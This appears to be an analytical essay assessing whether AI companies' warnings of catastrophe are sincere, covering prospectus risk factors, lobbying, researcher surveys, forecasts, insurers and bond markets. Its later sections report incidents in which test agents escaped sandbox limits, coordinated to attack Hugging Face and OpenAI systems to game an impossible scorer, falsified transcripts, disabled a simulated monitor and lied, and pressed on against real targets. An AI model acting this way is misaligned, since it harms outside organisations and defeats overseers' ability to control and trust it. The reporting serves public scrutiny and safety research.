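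If he is right, this counts against the theory that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares, since fear should be most useful for that in a prospectus. But Anthropic may be able to profit from the danger without frightening investors. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. They may be offering the company's carefulness as a reason to invest, which requires investors to accept that AI is dangerous but doesn't require the company to emphasize it.

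The financial details are more awkward for Anthropic than the talk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei had written in September that companies should pursue this process "very carefully, if at all". According to Mills, Anthropic has $750 billion of computing commitments, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion.

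These commitments make Amodei's promise to stop harder to believe. Anthropic could stop training new models and keep selling its existing ones, but it would lose customers to competitors while still having to pay its bills. A company that thought it might have to stop would have good reason to avoid such commitments. Stopping would also require the founders, who will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share, to be willing to ruin their company.

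### How the other companies' filings compare

Outsiders can't yet compare OpenAI's risk factors with Anthropic's because OpenAI filed its initial paperwork confidentially (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Altman ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and mentioning the work still needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Waiting could be a real sacrifice, but OpenAI had been weighing the advantages of staying private since June, so it might have waited anyway.

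SpaceX makes a better comparison, because Musk has put the chance of AI doom at around 20%. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) lists much more ordinary dangers, such as new AI laws in Europe, California and New York, and a "Spicy Mode" in xAI's chatbot Grok that might generate explicit content. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its risk factors, so SpaceX's filing evidently didn't go as far as Musk's own warnings. Former OpenAI employees tried to fill part of this gap by writing to investors about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to Encode AI.

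Wang found that SpaceX was also much more cautious about data centres in space in an early filing than Musk had been in public. Lawyers seem to tone down a chief executive's strongest public claims, whether they express Musk's hopes or Amodei's fears. A prospectus milder than the chief executive's essays is therefore poor evidence that the essays are insincere.

### What Anthropic has given up

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", people from outside groups such as METR who have roughly the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with these evaluators.

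A company whose warnings were hype would have good reason to keep evaluators out, because people who watched the daily work could embarrass it by reporting that progress was ordinary and the models harmless, or that it was hiding something worse than it admitted. How much this commitment proves depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish, and Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research.

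Amodei left the rest of his September plan to coordination between companies and governments, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. A month later it did slow down alone, though only slightly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Amodei's announcement on 30 November that the company was delaying a training run. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the details in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

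Lifland's group calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic loses from the delay and Lifland is describing what everyone else gains. Anthropic's loss matters more as evidence of its sincerity, but safety depends more on the gain to others.

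That cost may be smaller than the reward. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the delay eventually cost it 5% of its revenue for six weeks, it would lose about $390 million. But if good publicity raised a $2 trillion valuation by just 0.1%, the shareholders would gain $2 billion. Both percentages are guesses, but they show why a company that didn't believe in the danger could still have decided to wait. Anthropic might also have lacked the chips to start on time, since it admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated its computing needs before. Embedded evaluators could check whether it had enough chips.

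Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model to do research on more capable ones. The wait gives people time to find problems in a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated how much such waits would achieve if companies kept using them as AI took over more of the research.

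| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The medians of these very uncertain forecasts suggest that the 14-day wait would do more than the training delay, but only if Anthropic keeps to it. A sceptical company could easily try the wait once, but it would be much less likely to continue for years while its competitors put each new model to work immediately.

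A comment on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to working on alignment and safety. This is a sacrifice because such researchers are scarce. It may also be harder to fake, because the researchers would know if the move were only for show, and some of them might say so publicly, as Coxon did.

Amodei gives a reason why Anthropic, which had warned of catastrophe for years, didn't slow down earlier. He writes that AI models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks extra time would be far more useful now. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that slowing down became worthwhile only after Anthropic had become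 one of the leading companies.

### What the companies lobbied for

A company that thinks it can't usefully slow down alone should want laws that slow everyone. OpenAI's record in Europe is hard to reconcile with this. In May 2023, days before he signed the extinction statement, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, though he soon took this back. Time magazine reported the next month that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to weaken the law. In 2022, OpenAI had told them that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

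OpenAI could consistently believe that a superintelligence would be dangerous even though GPT-3 was harmless. But a company that thought the danger was entirely imaginary would have lobbied the same way, so the episode doesn't support the warnings. The episode also fits Bristow and colleagues' account of how a company could welcome rules only on future systems.

The companies have disagreed publicly about American state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are milder than SB 1047 and mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

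| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Endorsed it before it passed | Didn't endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Technology trade groups opposed it |
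| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law) | Raised concerns, then welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Technology investors funded a campaign against its sponsor |

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that safety rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. A company that feared catastrophe might prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but Congress was not close to passing one. OpenAI's opposition is therefore more likely from a company that wasn't very worried about catastrophe, or was more worried about liability. By September 2026 OpenAI had come to support mandatory rules, but by then the public was alarmed and regulation looked likely, so even an unworried company might have wanted to help write the rules.

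Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to explain as an attempt to keep out small competitors, because the law's main requirements, like those of the RAISE Act, apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cites this as an example of sparing smaller companies, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the exemption frees them from extra costs. However, SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of what the law requires.

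The companies and their leaders have also funded opposing political campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company that wanted only to limit the cost of regulation would have supported Brockman's side or given nothing. But $20 million is less than three hours of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, so the gift is stronger evidence of Anthropic's position on regulation than of how worried it is about AI.

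Amodei's most demanding proposal is the airplane-style testing he called for in June. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* reports that outside testers would have to examine any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or made by a company with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. If they found a severe biological, cybersecurity or autonomy risk, the government could block or delay the model.

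Anthropic would be among the first companies to face such tests. It might also gain from them, since it can afford testers and passing an official test would reassure cautious customers. With such mixed incentives, a company that did not fear AI could have made the same proposal.

The liability rules Amodei wants are stronger evidence. Reactor companies warned of a catastrophe and obtained a limit on what they would have to pay for one. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei writes that new rules should not weaken existing liability, that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than Congress. A company using fear to win favourable treatment would probably ask for a cap on damages and a single lenient national law. Amodei also publicly opposed a 2025 proposal that would have stopped states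 from regulating AI and put no federal law in place. So far, though, his position on liability has cost Anthropic nothing, because no court has made it pay for a catastrophe.

### Costs the companies have suffered

Anthropic's most expensive political dispute began in February 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could drive customers away however it ends.

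A company that cared only about money would probably have given in to such a large and powerful customer, even if refusing impressed some other customers. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for its principles. It is only indirect evidence that Anthropic fears losing control of AI, since surveillance is a form of misuse, and a person can object to autonomous weapons simply because they kill people.

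The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change its models. But the commission was asking about things that had gone wrong, and it might have done so even if neither company had warned of extinction.

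On 12 November, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported that month.

The harm a warning does to the speaker is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker could foresee it, and the executives who signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 probably didn't expect to read it in a lawsuit. Avoiding such warnings didn't protect Meta, which is also a defendant even though Zuckerberg has dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as hysterical. The lawsuit therefore doesn't show that past warnings harmed those who gave them. It may make future warnings more credible, because an executive who predicts a catastrophe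 now knows that the prediction could help a court shut down the company's research.

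## What people without a stake in AI companies think

Governments have set up two large groups of scientists to assess AI. Both concluded that people could lose control of it, but neither said how likely that is.

### The international assessments

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The contributors included Hinton, who fears AI could cause human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies commented on a draft, but the writing team decided what to include.

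The report found only early signs of the abilities AI would need to escape human control. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

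The report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". That doesn't mean the risk is low, and the report says managing it could require substantial preparation. Its reassurance about current models is also a year old. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include the break-outs of July 2026.

That same July, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found, more bluntly, that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stated that AI systems were not yet capable enough for people to lose control of them.

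These three opinions are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other scientists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on both. The Singapore document cites the *International AI Safety Report* for its reassurance about current models.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known survey, conducted in 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It randomly assigned each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

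| What might cause the disaster | Answers | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but the wording affected their answers too much for 5% to count as a measurement.

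About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of those who answered gave the disaster at least a 10% chance. If people who held that view were twice as likely as others to reply, a true share of 29% would appear as 45% in the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the questions and AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human existence. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underestimated how robust the survey's methods were.

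In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI specialists, with a response rate of only 4%. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. Asked an open question about what worried them most, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A larger group mentioned controlling or aligning future AI.

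The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation. In the London survey, 3% of respondents mentioned extinction, both in universities and in industry. If fear of extinction were mainly a sales pitch, people in industry should have mentioned it more often, although most of them don't work for the few frontier AI companies.

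More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that alarm has spread since 2024. But researchers may want a slowdown because of jobs or surveillance, so their support for one can't replace an estimate of the risk of losing control.

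People outside the field are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most expected something like human-level AI within a few years, and a sizeable minority feared that humans would lose control of it. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep it under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But the public has no special knowledge of whether AI will escape human control, and many people have probably formed their views from the companies' own warnings.

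Surveying the wrong people can distort results much more than wording a question badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people arriving at a talk at Harvard nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers. Their median estimate was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers'. People who already fear AI are presumably more likely to attend a talk about it.

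### What trained forecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that brought together specialists in various global dangers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The two groups debated for months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but hardly changed each other's minds.

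Superforecasters know how rarely dramatic predictions come true, and few of them have a stake in AI. But their track records come from predicting events a year or two ahead, which is very different from predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people whose short-range forecasts were more accurate were neither more nor less worried about extinction. The superforecasters' error about the Olympiad is a reason to distrust them on how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about what capable AI will do.

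A newer figure comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. In March 2026 its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). A forecaster who cares only about their score should answer zero, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Extinction forecasts therefore depend more on people's honesty than election forecasts do.

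### How independent the leading academics are

Hinton sold his company to Google in 2013 and worked there for a decade. When he left in 2023, he said he wanted to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He was also an early investor in Cohere, which sells AI to businesses. Neither connection gives him much reason to exaggerate, and he has said that part of him regrets his life's work, which most scientists would find painful to admit. But his warnings have made him far more famous.

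Bengio has stayed at the University of Montreal and doesn't depend on a frontier AI company for his living. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. LawZero would probably find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying about AI, but Bengio was already warning about AI two years before he founded it.

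The sceptics have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025, then started a company based on the idea that language models are a dead end. If today's models are about to become superintelligent, his company has made the wrong bet. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups. Narayanan has no comparable business, but he and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and their reputations would suffer if AI turned out to be as powerful as its makers say.

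*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the probability of doom as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%, which makes Bengio's more than 2,000 times higher. Money can't explain all of the disagreement among experts, because Bengio and Narayanan have some of the weakest financial conflicts of interest among prominent experts and still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Some of the most alarmed people outside AI companies used to work at them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). People who leave a company may give up their salary, but they keep the ideas they absorbed there and sometimes keep their shares. They can also go back, as Paul Christiano did in 2026 when, according to Axios, he joined OpenAI's board. That September he saw a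 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

### Insurers and bond markets

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a danger and customers if they overestimate it. In late 2025, several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Standard wording for such exclusions became available in January 2026.

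Insurers' main difficulty is that one fault could affect many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect claims of about $100 million a year and will rarely pay much more than $120 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but in one year out of 100 it will owe $10 billion. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but a $10 billion bill could bankrupt the insurer.

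The exclusions support Anthropic's statement to investors that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, but they aren't evidence that insurers expect one. Most of the claims insurers fear are about things like bad advice and defamation by chatbots, and excluding AI from ordinary policies lets them sell separate cover for it. They also have no reason to price the risk of extinction.

Bond prices may reveal more about extreme outcomes. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect to be either very rich or dead in 20 years have little reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract money. In a simple version of the theory:

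real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (growth × aversion to uneven income)

The real rate is the interest left after inflation. Suppose impatience is 1%, incomes grow by 2% a year and the last factor is 1. The rate is then 3%. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, and would raise the rate to about 4%. If people instead expected AI to make incomes grow by 20% a year, the rate would be 21%.

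Chow and his colleagues concluded in 2023 that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting either explosive growth or extinction soon. The low rates are strong evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because even Hubinger's 10% would add only about one percentage point, and government borrowing can move rates by that much. An investor who correctly predicts extinction also can't collect winnings afterwards, and gains only by spending more beforehand.

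Changes in interest rates over a few days are more informative than their level, because other influences matter less over so short a period. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, rates should have risen. Bond investors may have failed to see what was coming, but if AI companies were trying to convince them that the world was about to change completely, the companies did not succeed.

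### Chinese official statements

The Chinese Communist Party has no interest in raising Anthropic's share price, but in November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

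China has its own reasons to talk about the danger. Its companies are some months behind the American leaders, so an international slowdown could hurt them less, and global rules would give Beijing a say in what American companies build. The Chinese government also likes to control technology and may welcome an argument for doing so. But its warnings are awkward for Chinese AI companies too, and they undermine the claim that fear of losing control is just American marketing.

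Qiushi's warnings are less useful as evidence that the danger is real, because its writers were probably reacting to the same experiments as everyone else. Most of the published tests in which frontier models resisted control come from American and British researchers.

### How much agreement is worth

People with different interests can still make the same mistake if they have read the same arguments. Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the value of a large survey:

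effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between people's errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they all make the same mistake. With a correlation of just 0.05, the average answer of 1,321 researchers is only as reliable as that of about 20 independent people. Surveying a million more would barely help, because 20 (1 ÷ 0.05) is the limit at that correlation. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI researchers, but many of them learned about the danger from the same few writers, as employees of AI companies did.

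*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The arguments may be good and convince people who study them, or people who are already worried may read more about AI safety. Either way, the doubt of sceptics who have never heard the main argument isn't much evidence against it.

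### Surveys and forecasts that would say more

An experiment could separate Field's two explanations. Researchers would draw a random sample of AI scientists, pay them enough that most take part, and give a randomly chosen half the best arguments on both sides. If that half became more worried than the rest, familiarity with the arguments would be one cause of worry and not just a sign of it. The experiment would show whether the arguments persuade scientists who hadn't gone looking for them, though not whether the arguments are right.

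Asking the same people the same questions every year would show who changes their mind, and after which events. Scientists who changed their minds would be more informative than those who had always been worried. For example, one might have dismissed the danger until the July break-outs, while another might have become less worried after seeing how easily the companies contained them.

Forecasters should also make predictions that someone can check before any catastrophe. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics look for questions whose answers might bring their views closer together. By the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover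 by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even a yes would close only a small part of the gap, so a useful forecasting record would need dozens of such questions. These should include how often AI systems attempt these things unprompted and how quickly people stop them.

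## What outside checks of the companies' claims have found

Outside checks can show whether some of what AI companies say about their own models is accurate, which surveys and forecasts can't do. For example, outsiders can confirm that a software flaw exists or that a break-in happened. But they usually have to trust a company's account of how it trained a model or how hard it looked for problems, and they can't confirm a prediction about superintelligence.

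### GPT-2 and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions, so outsiders could study each one before the next came out. That August two recent graduates published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

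OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 was excessive, although the company had admitted that it wasn't sure it was making the right decision. It was roughly right about where the technology was heading, since machine-written spam became common a few years later, with much better models. Anthropic founders Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time, so the episode is part of their record too.

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders couldn't check most of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. But Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports, so that anyone could later check that it hadn't rewritten them.

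The main claim held up. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in its Firefox browser, whereas an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had Mythos attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no human defenders, however, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. The security firm AISLE found that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws when given the relevant code. Mythos may therefore have been less exceptional than it seemed, though locating that code is much of the work of finding a flaw.

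The Mythos warning, which Altman called marketing, was substantially true, though it may have been good marketing too. Both warnings were about misuse, so they are evidence of how reliable the companies' warnings are, not of whether people will lose control of AI. Two cases are too few to make a track record. The warning about Mythos deserved more trust because other people could soon test it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

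On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had done it. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face without any human telling them to.

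OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

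The agents launched the attack to cheat on their exercises. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the codes, so they spent days looking for a way to make their answers seem legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

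Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. Others had odd scruples. For example, one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to some data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into helping with a break-in). In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

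OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. Agents soon set up another board. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but they went on attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, the day agents gained full control of a group of its research computers.

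This is hard to explain as an advertisement. OpenAI did call the incident a "warning shot", a phrase that draws attention to the power of its models. But Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently, and OpenAI admitted to mistakes that make its security look poor to customers.

### What the investigators had to take on trust

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them a limited set of transcripts at first, then invited them back twice and supplied many more. After trying to trace a sample of 100 messages to the agents that sent them, they concluded that the agents in their final set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they thought they had seen a little over 90% of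 the activity.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The dates it chose left out the break-in to its own computers after 13 July, and it also excluded its safeguards and the question of how training had produced such behaviour. It could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators said where redactions mattered. They admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions.

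The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This is another weakness, and it will be harder to fix. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't catch the copies lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if they had. Unlike an aircraft, which doesn't alter its own flight recorder, the agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer.

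### Cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, across six of 141,006 test runs, in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

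| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually stopped |
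| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

In July Anthropic described the incidents it knew of as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. By October it had withdrawn that explanation. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the surrounding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it continue. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had coordinated with others, hidden evidence or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

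Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can judge that case for themselves. They have to trust Anthropic's summaries of the other cases until METR completes an investigation that Anthropic has agreed to.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 AISI runs. That is about one in five, compared with about one in 23,500 (six in 141,006) in the runs Anthropic searched. Internet access probably explains much of the difference. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time, while many of the runs Anthropic searched may never have had a working connection. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

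In March 2026 Meta confirmed a milder case, in which an AI agent posted advice on an internal forum without the permission of the engineer using it. A colleague followed the advice and exposed sensitive data to other employees for about two hours. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Such behaviour is evidently not limited to the two companies that warn about it most.

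### The objection that the safeguards were off

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had run the test with the model's guardrails turned off. The same was true of the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. Companies do this to find out what a model can do, since guardrails that block hacking would hide how well it can hack. But a sceptic can fairly say that we learn little about the products people use from a model that misbehaves after its makers remove its guardrails, tell it to hack something and give it an impossible task.

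OpenAI's own tests support the sceptic. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders haven't verified these figures, which favour OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

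The companies had switched off barriers around the models, but not the training that is supposed to make them behave well. Anthropic's models had been through their normal safety training. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Barriers will sometimes fail, and Anthropic says that Claude should behave appropriately when they do.

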